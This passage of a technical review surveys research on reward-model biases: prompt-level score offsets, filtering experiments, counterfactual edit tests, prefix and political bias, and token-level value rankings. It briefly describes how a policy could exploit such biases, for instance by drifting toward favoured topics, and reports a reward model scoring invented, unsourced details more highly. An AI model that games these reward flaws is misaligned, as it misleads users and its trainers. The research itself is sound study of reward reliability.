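Raw prompt averages are still far from ideal. If a filter kept each model's ordering within prompts but took the best possible number of answers from each prompt, the selected HelpSteer answers would average 0.36 to 0.48 points higher than under raw scores. Correcting the remaining errors within prompts would add only about 0.05 points. Most of the avoidable loss when filtering a pool therefore comes from comparing answers badly across prompts, and an offset could account for some of that loss.

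HelpSteer2 is a harder test for raw scores because its average ratings differ little from prompt to prompt, which leaves the scores few such differences to match. When the mean score of each prompt's two answers was subtracted, fewer of the kept answers were ones that people had rated below the other answer to the same prompt; the share fell from 21–27% to 10–18%. But the average rating of the kept answers also fell for all six models, by 0.01 to 0.24 points.

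The experiments that trained small reward models with correct, shuffled or no prompt means support the same conclusion. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran them at two model sizes and on two training sets, with five random starts each. At 30% retention, models trained with the correct means did better in every matched run, though the gains were modest. With 0.6 billion parameters and HelpSteer training data, the gains were 0.095 points over no means and 0.122 over shuffled means. With 1.7 billion parameters and HelpSteer2 pairs, they were 0.060 and 0.078.

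The share in these small models also depends on the training loss. On HelpSteer2, the larger models had an average share of 0.54 after Bradley-Terry training and 0.33 after regression on ratings of the same answers. This fits the theory that pairwise training does not constrain the prompt level. But models trained on shuffled means had a share of only 0.20, the closest of the three to the human figure, and they selected worse answers than models trained on the correct means. A low share can therefore mean that the reward model's scores do not reflect real differences between prompts.

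It is still unclear whether better selection produces a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data by raw score and by centered score, keeping 30% each time. Of the answers selected by at least one method, only 30% were selected by both. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Two judge models compared the results, and both comparisons were nearly even (51% to 49%).

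This is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter, because the experiment would miss a moderate difference between filters. Training had almost no visible effect, with the trained models winning only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from. In one version of the experiment, the judges also usually changed their verdict when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

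### Predicting the average score before any answer exists

To predict average scores from the prompt alone, Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models each wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and three reward models scored the answers. For each prompt and each pairing of language model and reward model, the target was the average of the 32 scores.

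The linear probe predicted each prompt's average using only the prompt's embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Its prediction is a weighted sum of those numbers. The probe was fitted on half of the prompts and predicted the averages for the other half. R-squared is the fraction of the variation in those averages that the predictions explain.

For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, the probe's R-squared was 0.46 to 0.59, depending on which language model wrote the answers. Within single categories it was lower, at 0.19 to 0.34 for mathematics and 0.39 to 0.49 for general chat. The overall figure is higher because it also includes differences between the category averages, which the probe can predict by recognising the kind of task.

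The probe predicted the other two reward models' scores less well, with overall values of 0.22 to 0.45, and the results did not follow the same pattern. For GRM-2B-RM, the probe explained 0.51 to 0.61 of the variation within coding, more than it explained overall. For mathematics answers by one Llama model, the value was −0.21, meaning the probe did worse than guessing the category average. Hasanaliyev and colleagues note that this reward model's scores for mathematics and instruction following lie close together, so the probe had little variation to explain.

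A predictable average might come from a predictable offset, predictable quality, or both. Quality certainly contributes. In a separate experiment on 12,000 multiple-choice questions, Hasanaliyev and colleagues scored right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 instead of using a reward model, so the scores had no offset. Predictions from the prompt were still good enough to choose which language model should answer each question. The probes trained on reward scores also predicted which of two language models would score higher on the same prompt, a comparison in which any offset cancels. Neither result shows how much of the 0.46 to 0.59 comes from offsets.

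The Poolwise results bear on both suggested explanations: that reward models learn a single scale from many prompts with few answers each, and that they give refusals low scores on any prompt. On HelpSteer, prompt averages correlated with human ratings even for reward models trained on preference pairs. That correlation, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not require, fits the idea of a roughly common scale. But the clustering on HelpSteer2 and the large errors in choosing between prompts suggest that the scale is only partly common.

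If refusals were the explanation, prompts with many refusals should keep their low averages when a fixed instruction replaces the prompt, because the answers stay the same. For most of the six models on HelpSteer, the averages changed almost completely. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also saw no large block of refusals in their data that would account for the predictions. This is evidence against refusals as the main cause, though the two studies used different reward models and prompts. A direct test would train otherwise identical reward models on data with different numbers of answers per prompt, or with the refusals removed.

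### Agreement across prompts can hide poor choices

Researchers commonly check a scorer by correlating its scores with reference labels over a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that differences between prompts can make this correlation misleading. In the study, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 was used as a judge, which is a general language model prompted to give scores, rather than a trained reward model.

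The judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. When choosing among four answers, the judge picked the top-labelled one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels. By these figures, agreement within prompts contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts have good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

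Here the labels cluster by prompt even more than the judge's scores do, so strong clustering in the scores is no sign of bias. On HelpSteer2, by contrast, reward scores cluster by prompt but the human ratings don't. It is uncertain how far the clustering in Landesberg's labels reflects human opinion, because Landesberg took them from an earlier data pipeline and treats them as an imperfect proxy for quality.

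Coarse scoring caused part of the judge's failure. The judge used only about 20 different values and gave tied scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. In a smaller test with four answers per prompt, however, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

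Other scorers show the same gap to different degrees. For all five judges, the overall correlation exceeded the correlation within prompts, but GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 within prompts and 69% of the possible improvement. On a set of mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, only 30% of the variation in the labels was between prompts, and the correlations were closer, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts. The overall correlation is most misleading when the labels differ mainly from prompt to prompt.

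Some developers instead want scores that are comparable across prompts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models on 186,000 answers from real conversations with chatbots. A language model read the user's next message and graded how satisfied the user sounded on four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The reward models learned to predict this grade for each answer separately, so their training did constrain the overall level of scores on each prompt.

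To test whether reward models' scores can be compared across prompts, Peng and colleagues used 948 answers from different conversations, each labelled as satisfying or not. They measured how often a randomly chosen satisfying answer outscored a randomly chosen unsatisfying one. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs.

The test favoured WildReward because the test's labels came from the same source, and much the same procedure, as WildReward's training data. Users may also complain more about some subjects than others, so a reward model that learned, for example, that people often complain about code would do better on this test without judging any answer more accurately. On HelpSteer's human ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no such advantage for WildReward. The answers it selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the six main models, and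 centering lowered that average by 0.165 points.

WildReward also shows how users' reactions to one subject can affect a reward model. Users often responded angrily when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues identified about 572 of these cases, about 0.3% of the training data, and corrected their labels. With the corrections, a smaller version of the model preferred the refusal on 90.4% of test prompts where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them.

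### From variation by prompt to variation by topic

The shares above reflect differences in prompts' length, difficulty, format and number of earlier messages as well as their topic, so none of them measures the effect of topic alone.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked at topic by dividing the HelpSteer2 prompts into balanced groups. In two such splits, the groups' average scores differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations for the released scorers and by 0.04 for the human ratings. When two equal halves differ by d standard deviations, the difference accounts for d²/4 of the total variance. A gap of 0.15 explains about 0.6% of it, and even the largest gap between long and short prompts, 0.39, explains about 4%. For the six main models, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance on the same dataset.

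However, splits this broad could easily miss a topic bias. Each half of the dataset contains many subjects, so if a reward model gives higher scores to cooking and lower scores to tax law, a half that contains both may have an ordinary average.

A finer analysis also left most of the clustering unexplained. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several statistical models to predict each score from an embedding of the answer, simple text features and a label for its topic group. These models explained 7% to 35% of the variation. After subtracting the predictions, differences between prompts still accounted for a share of 0.26 to 0.55 of the remaining variation, at most 0.10 lower than before. An embedding captures the subject of a text fairly well, so either most of the clustering has other sources or the subject affects scores in ways that these models could not learn from about a thousand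 answers.

The strongest sign of a domain effect is the gap Hasanaliyev and colleagues found for OpenAssistant-RM between predictions over all prompts and predictions within a category. The gap implies that average scores differ between chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. But these categories differ in task as well as subject, and a language model may write good letters but poor proofs, so the gap does not isolate an effect of topic.

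## Tests that change the prompt or the answer

To separate the effect of the subject from those of task and quality, an investigator can change only one thing in a text and score both versions with the same reward model.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, describe two ways to measure how much a reward model favours an attribute A, such as a list or a quotation. One compares answers that happen to have A with answers that happen to lack it. The other uses counterfactual pairs, and defines the bias strength as

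R(A) = average over prompts and pairs of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, same answer without A)].

Suppose a reward model gives an average score of 2.4 to answers that recommend seeing a doctor and 1.6 to other answers to the same health questions. The gap may exist because careful writers add the recommendation and also get more facts right. If adding the recommendation to a plain answer raises its score by only 0.1, something else about the answers accounts for the other 0.7. Counterfactual pairs can also test an attribute that almost never occurs in ordinary answers, which would contain too few examples to measure a correlation.

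The weakness of these tests is that an edit can change more than the topic. Investigators often ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it may also correct a spelling mistake or smooth a clumsy sentence. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting twice. Suppose an original answer that mentions football scores 2.0 and a rewrite without football scores 2.2, so football seems to lower the score by 0.2 points. A second rewrite puts football back and scores 2.5. It is fairer to compare the two rewrites, since both have been polished in the same way, and that comparison shows football adding 0.3 points.

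### Keeping the answers and swapping the prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt while keeping each pair of answers the same. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, on two of its training datasets. For each pair, they computed the reward gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, with the original prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. With the random prompts, the gaps still centred on their original values. For these pairs, the model's preference therefore depended mostly on the answers and very little on the prompt.

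This is compatible with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that wrong prompts sharply lower scores. If a wrong prompt lowers both answers' scores by three points, the gap between the scores stays the same.

Mao and colleagues split the score into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

The gap between two answers splits in the same way:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂).

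Here Δr₂ is the **prompt-free gap** and Δr₁ the **prompt-related gap**. Mao and colleagues explain the prompt-free gap as the preference the reward model would have if the prompt were unknown, and the prompt-related gap as what knowing the prompt adds. To compute the prompt-free gap, they look for the value of Δr₂ that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂) = 1/2.

Δr₂, the prompt-free gap, is the amount to subtract from each prompt's reward gap so that the reward model, averaged over prompts, has no preference between the two answers. Prompts that were more likely to produce these answers get more weight in the average. The left side of the equation falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so repeatedly halving an interval will find the value. If three equally weighted prompts give gaps of 3, 1 and −1, the prompt-free gap is 1, and the prompt-related gaps are 2, 0 and −2. Extreme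 values have limited influence, so gaps of 0, 0 and 6 give a prompt-free gap of about 1.1, although their mean is 2.

This method cannot detect a prompt offset, because the offset cancels in every gap. An answer-topic effect, such as a bonus for mentioning astronomy, goes into the prompt-free part because it is the same for every prompt. A domain-dependent criterion contributes to the prompt-related part because its effect on the gap changes with the prompt's subject. A large prompt-free gap does not prove bias, since a coherent answer is better than a garbled one on almost any prompt.

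Mao and colleagues then used the prompt-free gap to choose training data. At each step they trained on the sampled pairs with small prompt-free gaps and put the rest back for possible use later. They reason that when the preferred answer already has a large prompt-free lead, more training on that pair mostly strengthens a preference that ignores the question.

With a dataset built to mislead, in which labellers had preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs, the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In best-of-32 sampling, answers chosen by a reward model trained this way won 44.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, against 35.8% with ordinary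 training.

Some of these gains probably come from weakening length bias, and none of the tests isolates the effect of topic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward model may not split into a sum of two parts, so they do not use the prompt-related part on its own as a score.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct. Deleting the question changed the scores least, pairing solutions with other questions changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them most, especially on simple word problems.

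Deleting the question also hardly affected selection. A language model averaged 64.4% on four mathematics tests. Its average rose to 66.5% when a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when the question was removed from the reward model's input. Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models' scores depend more on whether the text is consistent than on whether it solves the problem. However, a solution usually repeats the numbers it uses from the question, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. The difference between a missing prompt and one that contradicts the answer matters for topic tests, because a reward model's scores may hardly change in the first case but change a lot in the second.

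### Tracing an answer back to its prompt

If an answer addresses its prompt, a reader should be able to work out roughly what the prompt was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) based a measurement on this idea in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They represented each answer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active features that people can often name. A simple decoder then predicted the prompt's embedding from those features. The squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings measures how far the answer strays from the prompt. To keep the decoder from relying on style, they trained it on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them by different language models.

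They tested it on 300 preference pairs about everyday help, mathematics and safety. The decoder placed the preferred answer closer to the prompt in 87.7% of comparisons with a longer or more flattering rewrite of that answer, but in 48.7% of comparisons with the rejected answer, about the same as guessing.

In these pairs, then, the rejected answer was about as relevant to the prompt as the preferred one, so the labels do little to teach a reward model that an answer should stay on topic. This may help explain why the gaps in the test of QRM-Llama3-8B depended so little on the prompt.

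Lu and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer answers that stay on the question. They lengthened good answers in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly while remaining polite and fluent. A conventionally trained reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time. Reward models do detect a completely wrong prompt. But if a reward model does not penalise mild drift, an answer-topic effect is possible, because a policy could steer towards a favoured subject without losing reward for relevance.

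Adding the decoder's measurement to the training loss raised the on-topic figure to 64.2%. It also reduced a preference between long and short versions of the same answer from about 75–25 to 52–48. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

However, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and by four points in a smaller model. A refusal of a dangerous request contains little of what the user asked for, so it looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues had already switched off the extra term for the most extreme 7% of training pairs to limit this problem. Relevance to the prompt is therefore a poor measure of quality on subjects where the right answer is to refuse. The decoder also does not detect when a relevant answer is false.

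### Adding a phrase about the speaker

The simplest way to edit an answer is to put a fixed phrase in front of it, which leaves the rest unchanged. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, with phrases such as "I am a woman." and "I am black." They trained reward models on Reddit questions and replies, where a reply with more upvotes counts as preferred, and on HH-RLHF, whose answers come from language models.

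They measured two effects. Auto-influence compares two copies of one answer with different phrases:

auto-influence = |share of copies with phrase 1 preferred to copies with phrase 2 − 0.5|.

Cross-influence puts the phrases on answers of different quality:

cross-influence = |accuracy with phrase 1 on the better answer and phrase 2 on the worse − accuracy with no phrases|.

Distinguishing auto-influence from cross-influence is useful for any topic test, because a reward model might favour a phrase whenever two answers are otherwise identical (high auto-influence), yet still rank a good answer above a bad one (low cross-influence).

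On answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, a reward model built from Llama 2 7B preferred the copy of an answer with "I am a woman." added to the copy without it in 98.8% of cases. The model's accuracy on unaltered answers was 79%. Adding the phrase to the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to the better answer raised it by 9.

The reward model preferred answers with "I am a woman." to answers with no added phrase in 98.8% of cases. Much of this preference may have little to do with gender, since the model also preferred answers with "I am a man." to answers with no added phrase in 93% of cases. Comparing the two phrases directly is a better test, and in that comparison the model chose the woman's version about 90% of the time. When the better answer had the man's phrase and the worse answer had the woman's, accuracy dropped by 9 points.

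The reward models' preferences depended on their training data. In all four Reddit forums that Kumar and colleagues tried, reward models preferred answers with any of the phrases to answers with none, and favoured the phrase about being a woman. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF preferred answers with no phrase. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a personal statement looks out of place in HH-RLHF because language models wrote its answers.

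The data also mattered more than the starting model. Before preference training, different language models favoured different phrases, but after training on the Reddit data they all favoured similar ones. This is strong evidence that this kind of bias comes from the preference data, but weaker evidence about domains, because each forum had its own reward model. To show that one reward model treats "I am a woman." differently in legal and academic advice, an investigator would have to test that model on both.

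Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen phrases and the original label. The phrases then carried no information about which answer was better, and they had much less influence on accuracy. Training with phrases about race also reduced the effect of phrases about gender, though less than training with the gender phrases. Accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed.

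### Testing many edits across several domains

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 reward models by making ten kinds of edit to preference pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Five change the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five change the answers by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding headings and lists, translating the text, or both translating it and adding structure.

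Counting only reversed preferences would miss smaller changes. Zang and colleagues therefore convert each score gap into a confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability σ(gap) that the preferred answer wins. If an edit reduces the gap from three points to one, confidence falls from 95% to 73%, although the ranking is still right. For each pair i, they record the drop dᵢ, which is the confidence before the edit minus the confidence after it. The effect size is

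mean of the drops / standard deviation of the drops.

To test whether the average drop could be chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times. If the edit has no systematic effect, a drop of 0.1 should be as likely as a rise of 0.1, so the flipped data should often show an average as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random flips and c is how many of them give a test statistic at least as large as the observed one.

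Testing 26 reward models with ten edits and five sets of pairs takes 1,300 tests, so a 5% threshold would produce about 65 false alarms if no edit had any effect. Zang and colleagues control the expected share of false alarms with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which makes the threshold for each test depend on the results of the others. Their version also allows for real effects being more common in one group of edits than in the other.

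By the paper's count, 21 of the 26 reward models failed on chat. Edits to answers reduced performance more than edits to prompts, and synonyms and translation reduced it most. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had no significant drop for any of the five prompt edits, but its effect sizes were 0.35 for synonyms and 0.44 for translation.

Many edits caused significant drops in chat and safety, but few did in mathematics or code. One reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, was very stable on code but fragile on safety. Zang and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to subjective standards, which make it easier for superficial features to affect the score.

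However, a reward model can also be stable because it cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its average confidence is near 50% before and after any edit, so it shows little or no drop and passes the test. An investigator comparing domains therefore needs to report accuracy on the unedited pairs as well as the drops.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether the measured risk matters in training. They chose five reward models with low risk on chat and five with high risk, then used each to train one policy on clean data and another on data with the same kinds of edits. When the reward model had higher risk, the policy trained on edited data tended to do worse against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation is strong, but it is based on ten reward models picked from the two ends of the range.

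### Searching for biases one topic at a time

In all of these tests, someone has to choose the edit in advance. Wang and colleagues automated the choice. They searched separately within 20 prompt topics, including Python debugging, medical advice and dream interpretation, because a reward model may favour something on one subject and not on others.

A check on known preferences supports this decision. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B favoured bold text but not lists. On 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks, it strongly favoured lists as well. An average over all subjects would have hidden that preference. It need not be a fault, because numbered steps may help someone changing a tyre.

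To separate faults from sensible preferences, Wang and colleagues also used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. J(A) is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the judge picks the version with attribute A, counting ties as half. They call A a bias when the reward model favors it (R(A) is above 0) but the judge more often picks the version without it (J(A) is below 0.5).

To start the search, a language model reads several answers to one prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring answers. Another model edits answers to add each feature, and the program keeps the features that the reward model rates highest and the judge rates lowest. A language model then suggests variations on these, and the cycle repeats. In the final checks, models from three companies make the edits, so that the quirks of any one model are less likely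 to explain the result.

The search produced 17 candidates in seven of the 20 topics, and ten of them held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words on questions about political opinions. It began with a proposal about spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward model's score. Variations led to doubled words, then to extra spacing, which raised the score by 0.91 points, and finally to triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 points and which the judge preferred only 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues later found the same preference on most, but not all, conversational topics.

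More worryingly, when questions were about invented events, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that quoted a named official without a source. Wang and colleagues then added false but plausible details to the answers. This raised the average score by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the altered version only 16% of the time.

In 16 of the 17 cases, more than 91% of edited answers contained the intended feature, and a separate language model usually rated the edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. For three features, though, more than 15% of the unedited answers already had the feature, so the measured effect is smaller than the real one.

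The method can't detect a preference for one topic over another, because Wang and colleagues kept edits small by steering the search away from features that would require major changes to an answer. It can find that a reward model scores answers higher when they quote an official, but not that it scores essays about astronomy higher than essays about football. The search can also miss features that rarely appear in the sampled answers, so there may still be bias in the 13 topics where it found none.

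### Political statements matched by policy

Another way to avoid rewriting is to generate matched texts from the start. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same policy and as similar as possible in style and length. Three publicly released reward models from that period all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

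To see whether this varied by policy, they fitted a regression that predicts each score from the reward model, the policy topic, the statement's lean, and the interaction between topic and lean. The estimated advantage of right-leaning statements on a topic is the overall effect of lean plus the adjustment for that topic. A negative value means that left-leaning statements have the advantage.

| Policy topic | General lean | Topic adjustment | Sum |
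|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.52 | −0.86 | −1.37 |
| Renewable energy | −0.52 | −0.34 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.52 | +0.17 | −0.35 |
| Taxation | −0.52 | +0.64 | +0.13 |

The adjustment for immigration could be due to chance. The adjustment for taxation is too large for that, but the sum of +0.13 is small compared with the standard errors of its two parts (0.14 and 0.18). These reward models were clearly less left-leaning on taxes than on climate, but it is uncertain whether they favoured the right. The regression also pools raw scores, so a reward model with a wider range of scores has more influence on the result.

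Both statements in a pair concern the same policy, so a general bonus for discussing climate would cancel out. The reward model's treatment of political lean varies by policy, so lean may be a domain-dependent criterion. But GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasively for one side, and a left-leaning statement about climate may also be closer to the scientific evidence. Fulay and colleagues did not collect quality ratings that would separate these effects from the effect of lean.

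They also trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing political content. These models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, though the lean again reversed on taxes. A simple model based on short word sequences did not show the same pattern on three of the four training sets, so differences in wording are unlikely to be the whole cause.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) later tested seven reward models, including two that Fulay and colleagues had used. Yang scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and 0.83 among political parties. The models' scores were closest to the answers of people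 from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched those of people with more extreme political views less well.

This does not look like a simple left-leaning bias, but the two tests measure different things. A reward model that gives similar scores to every survey answer will resemble a group whose opinions are divided, regardless of how it scores a pair of opposing statements. Yang also did not break the results down by policy, so the evidence for a contrast between climate and taxes still comes mainly from the three older reward models.

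### A two-by-two audit of topic

An investigator can test for bias toward a whole subject by varying the subject and the correctness of the answers independently. Suppose a reward model gives these average scores to correct and wrong answers to gardening and medical questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
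| Medicine minus gardening | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The topic difference is −1.0 because medical answers score one point lower on average when each subject has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Without that balance, the difference would also reflect how often the policy answers each subject correctly.

The reward model also separates correct from wrong answers less well in medicine, where their scores differ by 1.0, compared with 2.0 in gardening. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 73% probability of being preferred in medicine and 88% in gardening. Adding one point to every medical score would make the averages equal but leave the gap between correct and wrong answers at 1.0, so the smaller gap needs a different remedy.

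This assumes that the two sets of questions are equally difficult and have comparable answers, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

**Correctness.** Some wrong answers are much worse than others. If the wrong gardening answers recommend watering roses with seawater and the wrong medical answers give a slightly high dose, the medical gap should be smaller. Labelling errors also shrink the gap. If the true gap in medicine were 2.0 but a quarter of the pairs had their labels swapped, the measured gap would be 0.75 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.0. Mislabelling alone could then produce the whole loss of discrimination in the table.

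**Difficulty.** Investigators can match questions from different topics by how often a language model answers them correctly. But the answers to an easy question may still be hard to judge. If medicine is harder than other topics overall, matching also selects unusually easy medical questions, so the result may not apply to the questions patients ask.

If answers on different topics differ in length, length bias can look like topic bias. Matching their lengths can introduce a difference in quality, because a medical answer may have to leave out a necessary warning to fit a length at which a gardening answer is complete.

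A stricter design pairs each question with a version on another topic. One version is about how much plant feed a gardener needs for four litres of water at 30 millilitres per litre, and the other is about how much medicine a nurse needs for four litres of saline at the same rate. The correct answer to both is 120 millilitres, and both can have the same wrong answer, 90. Length, arithmetic and the size of the error match, and the sign-flipping test in *Reward Auditor* can show whether the average difference within pairs is more than chance. Changing a single alarming word can create similar pairs for prompts that only sound dangerous.

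Diluting a drug is a small part of medicine, so a reward model could pass this test and still score advice about symptoms unfairly. A developer might also want a wrong medical answer to score lower than a wrong gardening answer, because a wrong dose can kill a patient, while too little plant feed only means a few lost flowers.

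## Words and internal features that move the score

Small edits to an answer can't test whether a reward model favours one whole subject over another. One way around this is to score answers that only name a subject. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

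### Scoring every token

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, an emoji or a fragment of computer code. Reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Nine of the ten reward models came from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model. The largest of the ten had 27 billion parameters. All the answers share one prompt, so an offset that depends only on the prompt cannot affect their order.

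Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The one based on Gemma ranked variants of "love" highest, followed by words like "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. It scored slurs and words for rape and murder lowest. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of code such as ".assertFalse", but they also included "homosexuals".

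Changing "greatest" to "best" in the question made little difference to the rankings. Changing it to "worst" raised the scores of unpleasant words, so the rankings partly reflect how well a word answers the question. The "worst" ranking did not simply reverse the "greatest" one, because many tokens, including code fragments, scored badly on both, and a few, such as "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

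Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, Christian and colleagues found this effect clearly in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt, two for "best" and eight for "worst". Text on a subject with an unusual vocabulary, such as organic chemistry, might score slightly lower as a result, but one-word answers can't show whether the effect adds up over a whole page.

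### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The average rank correlation was 0.29 between reward models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models.

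Some of the largest disagreements involved whole subjects (ranks rounded):

| Item | Human rank | Average reward-model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low ranks for sexual and identity terms come from training against harmful answers. If a group's name appears mostly in rejected answers, a reward model may learn to lower the score whenever the name appears. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it because developers document their training data poorly. It also can't explain the low rank for electronics, which presumably isn't a sensitive subject. For technology and nature, they suggest that a model trained only on text may miss values that people get from physical experience.

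The human ranks are an imperfect standard too. Visitors saw pictures and may have ranked "Black people" highly to express support, rather than because they thought it a good answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. In a separate search for low-scoring strings of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A low score is right for the "worst" question, where the answer would be hateful. For the "greatest" question, comparing scores across religious and ethnic groups would be better evidence of bias than comparing any one group with "love".

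### Agency and communion

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. They used the Big Two dictionary, a word list that psychologists developed to measure two broad kinds of human concern. **Agency** words are about individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and **communion** words are about relationships, such as "friends" and "family". The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

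On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered medium.

The Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

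A second word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, gave a different pattern. On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction when the question asked about the worst thing. Those three look more like answer-topic effects because the same words keep the advantage whatever the question, whereas the agency difference depends on what the prompt asks.

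The same developer trained the first two reward models on the same preference data, so the data cannot explain the contrast between them. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models on which the reward models were built. On positive questions, agency words ranked higher by probability in Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier ones trained only to predict text.

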